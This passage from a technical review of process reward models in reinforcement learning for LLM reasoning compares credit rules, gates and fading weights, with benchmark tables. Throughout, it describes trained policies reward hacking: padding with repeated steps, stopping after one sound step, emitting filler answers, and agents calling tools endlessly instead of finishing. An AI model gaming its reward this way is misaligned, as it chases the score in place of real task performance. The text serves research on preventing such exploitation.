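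Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Training time falls by less because the PRM has to score every answer. If the PRM slows training as much as it did in the *PRPO* measurements, reaching that accuracy would take about half as long.

Training was also sensitive to how the mixed rewards were weighted. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at training step 365, even though a tenth of the problems had verified answers. Four training steps earlier, long, repetitive answers had begun to pass the final-answer check. Min-form credit gives a copied step no reward but doesn't penalise it either, and the verified reward reinforces every token of a correct answer, including the copies. Giving detected repetition zero reward did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself with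 near-synonyms that the detector missed.

### The lead on AMC23

The best result, an average of 53.3% for the combined reward against 48.3% for verified answers alone, depends almost entirely on AMC23, where the scores were 82.5% and 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% and 45.3%.

Every AMC23 score that Cheng and colleagues report for their own policies is a multiple of 2.5%, so the test probably has 40 problems. The gap between 60.0% and 82.5% would then be nine problems. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and report the best one from each run, but do not say what data they used to choose it. If they used the benchmark average, the choice would favour a checkpoint that happened to do well on AMC23.

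Chance probably doesn't account for all nine problems. For two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports spreads of 2.6 and 4.2 points on AMC23, compared with 1.0 and 0.7 on MATH-500. AMC23 is therefore several times noisier, but a gap of 22.5 points is still large compared with its spreads.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap in a partial replication, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a different set of about 57,000 problems. Training with PURE and verified answers gave 70.0% on AMC23, against 62.5% with verified answers alone. PURE's average lead across the same five benchmarks was 2.3 points, or about 1 point without AMC23.

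The other two policies give better evidence for combining the rewards because their leads barely depend on AMC23. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead is larger without it. A lead of about 3.5 points on four benchmarks doesn't depend on just nine problems, though it still comes from single runs and selected checkpoints.

### Whether summation is the cause

Cheng and colleagues call summation the main cause of the exploitation that PRMs produce. Their best evidence is a comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the same policy, PRM and training problems, changing the credit rule delayed the failure from training step 25 to step 270.

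Scoring by the minimum instead of the sum also made the reward smaller. Ten steps at 0.9 add up to 9, while their minimum is 0.9. The verified reward is 1 under both rules, so summing makes the step scores in this example about ten times as strong relative to the verified reward and the KL penalty. Under min-form credit, doubling the step scores was enough to cause a collapse. Cheng and colleagues report no run with the sum scaled down to the size of the minimum, which would have shown how much of the early failure came from scale and how much from the incentive to add steps.

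*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports the reverse experiment, which keeps min-form credit and changes the reward model. The researchers trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human step labels. The other learned without labels, from a language model's estimates of how plausible each possible position of the first error was. They ran each setting with three random seeds. The table combines their results with those of Cheng and colleagues for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on step scores alone.

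| Reward model | Summed scores | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human step labels | Collapse at step 25 | Collapse at step 270 in one study, before step 50 in the other |
| Trained without labels | No published run | All 532 steps without collapse |

With the human-labelled PRM, min-form credit failed almost as early as summed credit had in the original study. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent exploitation in any of the three policies, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model exploitation came earlier with them. The PRM trained without labels did better, but it did not always prevent exploitation, since Qwen2.5-7B learned to stop after one step when trained on its scores.

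The arithmetic suggests why a tenth may be too little. Suppose the minimum score is 0.75 for a sound solution or a bare plan and −0.70 for a failed solution, as in the nine-step example. The verified answers add only 0.1 to the reward for success, averaged over all problems. Attempting a solution then has a higher expected reward than stopping at the plan only if the policy succeeds more than about 94% of the time. In the stable runs, the policies presumably had not yet produced the shorter answers often enough to learn from them.

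A PRM's skill at finding errors does not seem to determine how well it resists exploitation. The PRM trained without labels lasted longer than Cheng and colleagues' PRM, though its average F1 on ProcessBench is about nine points lower. The difference seems to come from how each PRM scores text that has no errors because it has no solution, which ProcessBench doesn't test.

Zhang and colleagues also blame the reward model, because they think most PRMs judge each step in isolation and have no clear link to the final outcome. Their own model's step rewards are never positive and are also summed, but a policy trained on them without verified answers did not collapse. Summation alone is therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

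Surveys have treated the question as more settled than this. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) credits PURE with a theoretical analysis showing that min-form credit gives better-calibrated rewards. PURE's analysis is an argument that the minimum keeps returns within the range of the scores, plus the nine-step example, and neither measures calibration. Pan and colleagues instead treat credit-assignment bias and length bias as symptoms of one problem, the tension between optimising a stand-in for good reasoning and optimising the reasoning itself.

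The two sets of experiments are compatible. The credit rule determines which edits raise the return, so summing positive scores rewards padding and taking the minimum rewards leaving things out. The reward model determines how much the policy gains from those edits. A designer who switches from a sum to a minimum should therefore watch for short answers more than long ones.

### Products and first errors

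Multiplying the step scores is similar to taking the minimum, since one low score pulls down the whole result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which each step's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. These rewards sum to the logarithm of the product, so ordinary summing code implements the rule. No step can earn more than zero, because a probability is at most one.

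The rule for combining step scores hardly matters when ranking finished answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found that ranking eight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers by the product of their step scores gave 57.8% average accuracy, against 57.6% for using the last step's score. The paper also cites earlier work that found little difference between the product and the minimum.

In training, the product of the step scores has a stronger bias against length. A's four scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.66, and B's scores multiply to 0.10. A correct forty-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step gets 0.015, less than the wrong answer B. At 0.99 per step it would get 0.67, so using the product requires a PRM that scores sound steps very close to 1. The product also rewards stopping early, since B would get 0.81 if it stopped after its second step.

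*SCOPE-RL* (2026) puts bounds on the product. It labels the steps of an answer and computes the share $r_k$ that falls into each of four kinds of flawed or low-value step. The process reward is

$$Q = S_u \cdot \prod_{k=1}^{4} (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \ln(N+1)}$$

where $S_u$ measures the density of useful steps, each $\lambda_k$ is below 1, and the last factor shrinks slowly as the length $N$ grows. No single kind of flaw can reduce the reward to zero, as it could in a plain product, and length cannot make up for poor quality, as it could in a sum. With $\lambda_k$ at 0.5, an error in one step out of four costs 12.5%. Density is a ratio, however, so an answer that stops after two useful steps keeps a high $S_u$ and has no errors to subtract. The formula needs some other reward for finishing the problem.

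*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) moves credit assignment into the training of the PRM, which learns from outcome labels how to divide credit among the steps. The paper marks the end of each step with a double line break, which one of Cheng and colleagues' policies learned to leave out.

Another objection to min-form credit is that sound steps before an error can get the same return as the error, as the two opening steps do in B. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers sampled during training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. The correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. They also tested whether such openings were worth keeping. On eight of the thirty 2025 AIME problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached a right answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening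 of a failed attempt.

Liu and colleagues use the PRM only to find the first error, defined as the first step that scores below 0.8. In a wrong answer, every token before the error has a return of 0.5 and the rest have 0, while every token in a correct answer has 1. B's first two steps would get 0.5 and the other two 0. The policy exploited the first version of this reward by splitting a large faulty step into many small ones, so that more of the text came before the error. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the last part of the correct opening, a stretch as long as the prompt, and the number of steps fell substantially. By the formula, this change also removes the reward for stopping right after a sound opening, because the end of the answer then falls in the unrewarded part.

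Compared with GRPO with verified answers, that change raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 33.7% to 35.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6% to 38.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.9% to 44.8% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Mixing the average step score into the reward did worse than GRPO alone on all three models. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with min-form credit, so whether crediting the correct opening works better than penalizing it for the error is still unknown.

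## Changing the reward model so that extra steps earn nothing

Clip, Delta and min-form credit keep the same PRM but change how the training code uses its scores. Another option is to train the reward model so that an extra step adds nothing to the plain sum of its outputs. Zhang and colleagues did this in September 2025 with conditional reward modeling, in which the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole answer is correct.

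### From the chance of an error to a step reward

Let $z$ be the first step after which a solution can no longer reach the right answer. For each step, the reward model estimates the chance that this step makes the fatal error, given that no earlier step did:

$$h(t) = \Pr(z = t \mid z \ge t)$$

The chance of getting through the first $t$ steps without a fatal error is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

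$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr)$$

The reward for step $t$ is $r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$, and over an answer with $T$ steps these rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr) = \log S(T)$$

Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, $\log(1 - h)$ is at most 0, so no step can earn a positive reward. A harmless copy of an earlier step earns zero if the model assigns it $h = 0$, and a negative reward otherwise.

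If three steps have $h$ values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.95, their rewards are −0.02, −0.02 and −3.00, and their returns are −3.04, −3.02 and −3.00. The two sound steps get about the same penalty as the third, much as they would under min-form credit.

Training uses three losses. For a correct solution, the loss is $-\log S(T)$, which pushes every $h$ towards zero. For a wrong solution, $-\log(1 - S(T))$ pushes $S(T)$ down, and a third loss raises $h$ at the first fatal step and lowers it at earlier steps. The labels come from the Math-Shepherd dataset, which labels each step by whether continuations from it can reach the right answer.

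Only the second of the three losses is new, although the derivation makes more of the method seem new. The first and third together are the usual loss for a PRM that learns to find the first error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses the same formula. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 128 answers on MATH-500, removing the third loss lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without the second loss, so its contribution is unknown.

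### Whether stopping early pays

An empty answer contains no step that could be fatal, so its $S$ is 1 and its reward is 0, the highest reward any answer can get.

Until an answer is finished, $S(t)$ reflects the errors the policy has made so far but not the risks still ahead. It therefore differs from the likelihood of eventually reaching the right answer from the current state, although Zhang and colleagues describe $\log S(t)$ as the log of that likelihood. $S$ starts at 1 on every problem, however hard, and can only fall, whereas the chance of eventual success starts low on a hard problem and rises as the difficult steps go well. The two agree only once the answer is finished.

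Suppose the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, and that $S$ ends near 1 for a correct solution and at 0.02 for a failed one. A correct solution then earns about 0 and a failed one earns −3.91, so an attempt earns −2.74 on average. Writing one sound opening step with $h = 0.02$ and then stopping earns −0.02. Attempting the problem earns more on average only if the policy succeeds more than 99% of the time. Adding a verified outcome reward of 1 lowers that threshold to about 79%.

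Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that policies find this exploit. Raw scores from the ordinary PRM and the step-ranking model PQM had produced very long, repetitive answers. When the team used the logarithms of those scores as rewards instead, answer length collapsed in both runs. Only the transformation of the scores had changed, not the kind of reward model.

A third variant kept the conditional model but gave a reward of $1 - h$ per step. This reward is never negative, so it should favour padding, yet Zhang and colleagues report that answers became shorter here too. The variant's reported accuracy is also identical to the logarithmic PRM's on four of six benchmarks, so one of the two rows may contain a misprint.

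Training stayed stable with $\log(1 - h)$ as the reward, possibly because sound steps receive very little penalty. If a PRM scores sound steps at 0.9, taking the logarithm gives a penalty of 0.105 per step, or 2.1 over twenty steps. If $h$ is 0.005 on sound steps, the penalty over twenty steps is 0.1, so the policy gains almost nothing by shortening the answer. Another possible reason is that the policy rarely sampled unfinished answers, so it had few to learn from. Zhang and colleagues don't report how their model scores openings or empty answers, so both explanations remain possible.

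Other reward models give high scores to responses that stop after one correct step. A policy learned to write such responses in some of the runs in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, and the six printed samples, from training steps 100 to 500, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Taking the logarithm of these scores gives a penalty of 0.01 to 0.06, which is smaller than almost any full solution would receive.

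Scoring the end-of-answer marker could close this gap by giving an unfinished answer a high $h$ where it stops. It would also help against the "Thank you." answers. The marker would need its own score, separate from the last step's, because the steps of an unfinished answer also begin many correct solutions. With a shared score, the loss would push $h$ up for the unfinished answer and down for the correct solutions.

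### What the shaping theorem guarantees here

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with $\Phi = \log S(t)$ as the potential and $\gamma = 1$, and cite the theorem that such shaping leaves the optimal policies of the original reward unchanged. The runs without verified answers have no original reward, so every policy is equally optimal before shaping and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

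There is no original reward and the starting potential is $\log 1 = 0$, so an answer's total reward is its final potential, $\log S(T)$. The training objective therefore consists entirely of a leftover term that should not influence the policy. If Zhang and colleagues had set the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, every answer would have earned a total of 0.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper to support their choice of potential.

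Adding a verified outcome reward doesn't restore the guarantee, because the total still includes the final potential. A correct answer with $S(T) = 0.2$ earns $1 - 1.61 = -0.61$, which is less than the opening step alone earns.

### Results without verified answers

The runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and four answers per problem. The table shows accuracy (%) on MATH-500, two harder collections (Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), and three small competition sets. The runs in the first four rows used no verified answers.

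| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 57.5 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 26.6 | 13.3 | 70.0 |
| Conditional | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 23.3 | 67.5 |
| Verified outcome only | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 16.6 | 62.5 |
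| Conditional + verified | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 72.5 |

The conditional reward did better than the ordinary PRM on every benchmark, and the PRM run's training curves showed a collapse, so the difference between the two is credible. The conditional reward's lead over verified answers is less certain. It averages 4.9 points over the six benchmarks, but 4.2 of those points come from solving eight more problems on the three small benchmarks, which have about 100 problems in total. On the three larger benchmarks, the lead is 1.3 to 1.6 points.

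The conditional reward's most striking result is 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems, against 8 for PURE and 3 for the ordinary PRM. At that accuracy, a 30-problem test has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. When verified answers were added to the conditional reward, the score fell to 10 problems, although the other five benchmarks improved. Zhang and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs for this table. The results are close enough that a second run could easily change the order of PURE, the conditional reward, and the conditional reward with verified answers.

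The repetition measure also has limits. It strips out code and formulas, calculates the share of two-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones, does the same for three-word sequences, and keeps the higher share. A 20-word sentence written ten times scores about 0.9. The conditional run avoided the near-total repetition of the ordinary PRM and PQM runs. In one failed sample, the policy had all the information it needed to find that a sum was 81, but it wrote "9 · 99" and then repeated fragments of the problem until only "Let" and "Let9" were left.

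A reward that is never positive encourages a model to cut its answers short. A low repeat score does not rule this out, because a one-line answer repeats nothing. A designer who uses such a reward also has to plot answer length and the share of answers that reach a final result.

### Ranking steps by expected success

PQM gives each step a value for how likely the solution is to succeed, but its ranking loss trains only how the steps rank against each other within a solution. Adding the same constant to every value in a solution doesn't change that loss, but it does change the policy's reward. For example, adding 0.5 to every step raises the total of a ten-step answer by 5 and makes each further step worth 0.5 more. The ranking loss therefore doesn't determine whether an extra step should earn anything.

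Ranking helps more when a model chooses among finished answers. In the best-of-128 test on MATH-500, PQM reached 55.8%, compared with 54.6% for the ordinary PRM and 56.6% for the conditional model. Zhang and colleagues note that PQM's values are comparable only between solutions that begin with the same correct steps, which is a serious limitation when the training update compares separate answers to the same problem.

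### Assessing the answer in words

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score. If it reads the finished answer first, it can detect that the solution stops halfway or repeats itself. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that generative models usually choose better answers than scoring models built on the same language model, but take longer to run. It finds the case for step rewards weaker in reinforcement learning, because rewards for whole answers can do better.

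Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result for answer selection. When choosing the best of 16 answers on MATH-500, their conditional model reached 56.4%, compared with 55.2% for GenPRM and 51.2% for R-PRM, two generative models that assess steps in writing. They used the released versions of both, which have different base models and training data from their own model, so the result is weak evidence about generative scoring itself.

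None of these figures measure resistance to exploitation. The training runs that do are discouraging. Policies exploited the generative rewards in *ScalePRM* by appending solved problems and changing the number of steps, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments by repeating critiques. A reward model that reads the whole answer has the information it needs to reject padding, but it may not use it, and a policy can search for wording that distracts it.

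### Training on repetitive answers

The obvious fix for copying is to train the PRM on copied steps labeled as bad (repetitive negatives). Nobody seems to have published a training run with such a PRM, so there are no accuracy figures to judge it by. The fix also needs a reward rule that turns low scores into penalties. If the reward is a plain sum of step scores, a copied step scored at 0.05 still adds 0.05 to the total. Summing the logarithms of the scores instead would subtract 3.0 for each such copy.

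Labeling copied lines as fatal also conflicts with what the conditional model estimates. Copying a correct line does not make the right answer unreachable, so the true $h$ is 0. Such labels penalize copying, but $S(T)$ then no longer estimates the chance of a correct answer, and a policy loses reward for restating a result before using it.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) separates the reward for a good workflow from the penalties for individual commands. It trains agents that run commands, and part of their reward comes from a language model that judges whether the agent followed a sensible workflow, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting code. An agent could satisfy that judge by running the same test several times. A separate reward for each command, computed by programs instead of a learned model, gives −1 for listed patterns, including consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing, and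 0 otherwise. Because this reward is never positive, an agent can't gain from it by running extra commands. But the list covers only patterns that someone thought of, and an agent could avoid the consecutive-repetition check by putting a different harmless command between two identical ones.

### Retraining on the policy's current output

Every repair so far is made to the reward model before training starts. Retraining the reward model during the run would let it learn from each new exploit. The closest results come from Prime, which uses verified answers to update an implicit reward model alongside the policy. In Zhang and colleagues' table, Prime scored 81.2% on MATH-500, five points above training on verified answers alone, but 29.4% on Minerva Math, nine points below. Its overall lead across the six benchmarks was 0.9 points. The table has no Prime run with a frozen reward model, so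 it doesn't show how much the updating contributed.

For explicit PRMs, which score steps from labels, no one seems to have published such a run. One obstacle is that the conditional model needs some labels marking the first fatal step, and these take more work than labeling whole solutions by their verified answers. In the best-of-128 test, the model reached 38.2% with none of the fatal-step labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 55.0% with half. A designer could check every answer and locate the first fatal step in only a sample of the wrong solutions.

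The other obstacle to retraining the reward model is timing. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on human labels, which took about 4.25 hours on eight H200 GPUs. Qwen2.5-7B began exploiting that PRM around training step 30, so retraining it every hundred steps would have been too late. The updates would have to be smaller and more frequent, or start from answers in which the designer has already found exploits by hand.

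One round of retraining may also not be enough. In one run against that PRM, the policy first gave empty or extremely short answers. Around step 300, with the PRM unchanged, it switched to continuing the prompt with sentences such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly". Labelling the empty answers as failures would have left the second exploit available, so each retrained version needs the hand-editing test again before the policy trains on it.

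## Tying step rewards to the verified outcome and fading them out

If a designer cannot make the PRM safe, they can limit how much of the total reward depends on it. Four rules for combining step scores with the verified outcome reward do this to different degrees. Let $S$ be the sum of an answer's step scores and $\alpha$ their weight. As before, $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the outcome reward. The table shows each rule applied to answers A and B from the hand-editing test, with and without ten padding steps, using $\alpha = 1$ and $w = 5$.

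| Rule | Total reward | A | A, padded | B | B, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $wC + \alpha S$ | 8.6 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Gate | $C\,(w + \alpha S)$ | 8.6 | 16.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus above average | $C\,(w + \alpha \max(0, S - \bar{S}))$ | 5.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading, once $\alpha$ reaches 0 | $wC$ | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third rule, $\bar{S}$ is the average of $S$ over the correct answers in the group, here A and padded A. The gate and the bonus both stop a wrong answer from getting any reward, but padding a right answer still increases its reward under both. Replacing the sum of scores with their average removes that gain, because padded A averages 0.83 and plain A averages 0.90.

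### Sizing a fixed weight

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) applies the fixed sum to each token, giving token $t$ the reward $r_t = w_g G + w_s S_t$, where $G$ scores the whole answer and $S_t$ scores the text around the token. The algorithm accepts any signal as $S_t$, so choosing a safe signal and safe weights is up to the designer. For mathematics, it scores every step after the first error as zero by default. Padding after a detected error therefore earns no step reward, but padding before it can still earn some.

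At the weights in the table, six padding steps at 0.9 outweigh a correct answer, so a fixed weight is safe only if the number of paid steps has a limit. If the training code pays at most $N$ steps and no score exceeds 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one when

$$w > \alpha N$$

With an outcome weight of 5 and a limit of 40 steps, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.125.

This condition is weaker than it looks, because padding can also lower the chance of a right answer. Suppose a policy normally writes four steps and could write 36 more that score 0.9 each. At a weight of 0.125, the extra steps earn 4.05, which makes up for a drop of 81 percentage points in the chance of earning the outcome reward. To keep padding from lowering accuracy by more than 5 points, the designer has to limit what the extra steps earn to 0.25, which requires a weight below about 0.008. Averaging the scores allows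 a larger weight, because an average can change by at most 1. A weight of 1 then offsets a drop of at most 20 points, and a weight of 0.25 offsets a drop of at most 5.

Neither limit removes the incentive to pad. Under GRPO, the rewards for answers with the same outcome differ only in their step-reward component, and standardisation magnifies that difference however small the weight on step rewards is.

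The designer should also count the problems that have no verified answer. Cheng and colleagues verified answers for a tenth of their problems. On the rest, $w$ was effectively zero, so no step weight would have satisfied the condition.

### Paying only for correct answers

*ReCode* (2025), apparently a later version of a method that first appeared as Posterior-GRPO, trains models to generate code. A reward model scores the policy's reasoning between 0 and 1, and the policy receives this score only if its code is functionally correct, so good-looking reasoning cannot compensate for broken code. Each answer gets only one such score, so the policy also cannot accumulate reward by adding steps.

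*ReCode* presents the gate as a way to learn from groups in which every answer is correct. Standard GRPO gives all of those answers an advantage of zero, while the gated score still separates better reasoning from worse. But standardising the scores can exaggerate small differences. Suppose four correct answers have reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. After standardising, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as the outcome reward alone would give the only wrong answer in a group of four. If the reward model's scores can be off by 0.1, the update may discourage a correct answer because of noise. A designer can avoid this by dividing by a fixed constant instead of the standard deviation, or by setting a minimum for the standard deviation.

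The gate gives no guidance when every answer in a group is wrong, which is when a policy most needs it. It also depends on the outcome check, so if the tests are too weak to catch faulty code, that code receives the reasoning reward as well.

A gate can still punish a correct answer if step scores can be negative, because a large enough penalty leaves it with less than the 0 that a wrong answer earns. The bonus rule rules this out, because nothing below zero enters the total. Zheng and colleagues, whose reward compares each correct answer with an expert's solution, use a base reward of 1 and a bonus weight of 0.5:

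$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\max(0, \hat{b}) + p & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{b}$ is the answer's similarity to the expert solution minus the average similarity of the correct answers in the group, and $p$ is a small penalty for breaking the required format. The similarity comes from an average over tokens, so it does not grow with length.

Zheng and colleagues trained two base models ten times with each reward, far more runs than most results in this field are based on. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, first-attempt accuracy was 1.1 points higher for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.2 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter one than with GRPO on the outcome reward alone. Accuracy on these benchmarks was below 10%, so the relative gains are large. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, but the individual results are less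 certain than the paper's paired significance tests suggest. On one contest the smaller model went from 2.42% to 3.18%, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.2 points across runs, and an unpaired test gives a $t$ value of only about 1.5. When they dropped the outcome reward and kept only the similarity reward, accuracy fell well below the GRPO baseline.

### Fading the step weight

If the weight on step rewards falls to zero during training, only the verified reward remains by the end. *RL Tango* reduced its step weight this way, but made other changes at the same time. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) directly compared a fixed weight with a fading one.

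The paper trains Qwen3.5-9B as an agent that edits movie trailers. The agent can call tools in each turn, such as to look at frames or check the sound, and must deliver an edit within 100 turns. The four types of task are choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions (called Fine Cut). The outcome reward scores the delivered edit, and a missing edit gets zero. A language model also scores every turn, giving +1 for new relevant information or real progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for errors.

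The advantage for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome, $r_{i,t}$ is the turn's score, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn number in the other attempts and this one. One run kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then used $\lambda = 0.5\,[1 - (u - 20)/10]^3$ at update $u$, which reaches zero at update 30. The cubic curve drops quickly: $\lambda$ is 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25.

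The table shows average scores on 81 held-out tasks, the average number of turns, and the share of attempts that ran out of budget.

| Training | Fine Cut | All tasks | Turns | Out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Fading step weight | 0.293 | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

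With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent continued calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. On the shot-choosing tasks, it scored 0.482, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and about the same as the score for selecting every available shot.

The agent exploits the step scores even though each turn gets only its own score and an extra turn adds nothing to the credit of earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent overused habits that had helped it early on. The formula points to a more specific cause. Suppose that at turn 30 one of eight attempts writes its answer file, which the judge scores 0 as routine work, while the other seven inspect new footage and score +1. The finishing turn gets a process term of −2.47, or −1.24 after weighting. If half of the eight attempts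 eventually succeed, a success has an outcome advantage of +0.94. Even a successful attempt then has a total of −0.30 on the turn where it finishes, so the update makes finishing less likely.

The judge could do little to prevent this, because it penalises repetition only when the agent issues the exact same command three turns in a row, the outputs match, and there is evidence that the work is redundant. An agent that looks at a different frame each time avoids the penalty.

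Zhao and colleagues report an average score of 0.568 with the fading weight and 0.559 with outcome-only training. These averages exclude Fine Cut and cover the other three task types, which make up 55 of the 81 tasks. The gap of 0.009 is too small to mean much, and it shrinks to 0.006 if every task counts equally. The gap comes entirely from the fifteen ordering tasks, where the average rose by 0.052, a total gain of less than one task's full marks. Scores on the other two types fell slightly.

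Fine Cut gives better evidence for step rewards, with 0.293 against 0.201, and accounts for nearly nine tenths of the overall lead. A single outcome reward should also work worst on this task. By the judge's ratings, the untrained model mixed good and bad turns much more in its Fine Cut attempts than in its other attempts, and outcome-only training gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. However, the Fine Cut score comes entirely from language-model judges, and each result comes from one training run. Zhao and colleagues also chose the fading period after seeing the fixed-weight run, so the comparison favours the schedule they picked.

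Their schedule probably won't transfer to other rewards. Cheng and colleagues' policy collapsed at training step 25 under summed scores, and this schedule would have kept the weight at full strength for the first 20 of those steps. Fading the weight late may not repair the damage, since GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every answer fails. It is safer to start reducing the weight while the verified reward is still rising, and to start sooner if the two rewards begin to diverge. Some habits remain after the weight has faded. The agent trained with the fading weight ran out of budget 6.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for outcome-only training, and made almost twice as many tool calls.

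### Making the verified reward finer

Designers can also give partial credit without a learned step score. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. Each task comes with its own set of tests, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

where $P$ is the number of tests that pass. They call this a dense process reward, but the policy receives it once, on the last token, and PPO's critic spreads the credit over earlier turns. The reward is finer than pass or fail without being more frequent.

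The reward is the number of passed tests divided by 20, rather than the pass rate, because the harder tasks have more tests. Passing ten of twenty tests earns 0.5 and passing two of four earns 0.1, while a pass rate would give 0.5 to both. The divisor is near the 90th percentile of tests per task and stays fixed throughout training. Dividing by the highest count in each batch would let one unusual attempt change the reward of all the others.

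The tests cap the policy's reward, which limits how much it can gain from padding, but it can still earn more by working longer to pass another test. In trial runs with 27-billion-parameter models, the number of turns grew out of control, and subtracting a length penalty did not stop it. For the final run, Yang and colleagues left the penalty out and monitored the number of turns and the length of each attempt. Turns roughly doubled from 10.4 to about 20.7 and then levelled off, while the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, continued to improve. They take this as a sign that the policy was using the extra turns to pass more tests.

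The evaluation results are less reassuring, because the trained model averaged 94.4 turns per task, up from 31.5 for the checkpoint it started from. With the extra turns, its score on the hardest tasks rose only from 30% to 33%. On six unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, it used between 164 and 473 turns before timing out. Turns can also rise for reasons unrelated to the reward. In one run, the agent's summaries of its own history had a fault that made it repeat finished work, which raised average turns from 22 to 30, and a length penalty would not have fixed the fault.

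Training raised the benchmark score from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 47.2%, but it started from a weaker model and used different tasks, so the comparison does not show how much partial credit contributed. The tests run in the sandbox that the agent controls, with no check for tampering. Yang and colleagues relied instead on removing exploitable tasks beforehand.

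### The case for leaving step rewards out

DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in January 2025, lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, step labels are either unreliable or expensive, and a policy trained against a learned PRM ends up exploiting it, so developers have to keep retraining it. DeepSeek concluded that the benefit did not justify the extra computation at large scale, but said its failure did not show that the approach could never work.

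Later results mostly confirm the first problem, since policies learned to split, merge and remove steps whenever the credit rule rewarded it. The PRM trained without human step labels partly answers the second objection, because it lasted through a full run on one model. With the credit rules and gates, runs that had collapsed quickly stayed stable for a few hundred training steps, but several still failed later. The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that a shortage of step-level labels may explain why PRM scores are noisy enough to exploit. However, better labels would not have helped where policies were rewarded for correct but useless steps.

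The objection about compute still stands. In the *PRPO* measurements, a PRM lengthened each training step by more than 70%, and Gao and colleagues' best combination added 0.4 points of greedy accuracy on average. There is also a theoretical reason to expect small gains. Zhao and colleagues cite the argument in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that outcome-only GRPO already contains a process reward. When several sampled answers share an opening, the update credits that opening with their average result, which estimates how promising it is. The estimate is poor when few answers share an opening, as on long tasks where attempts diverge early. This is consistent with the larger gain on Fine Cut.

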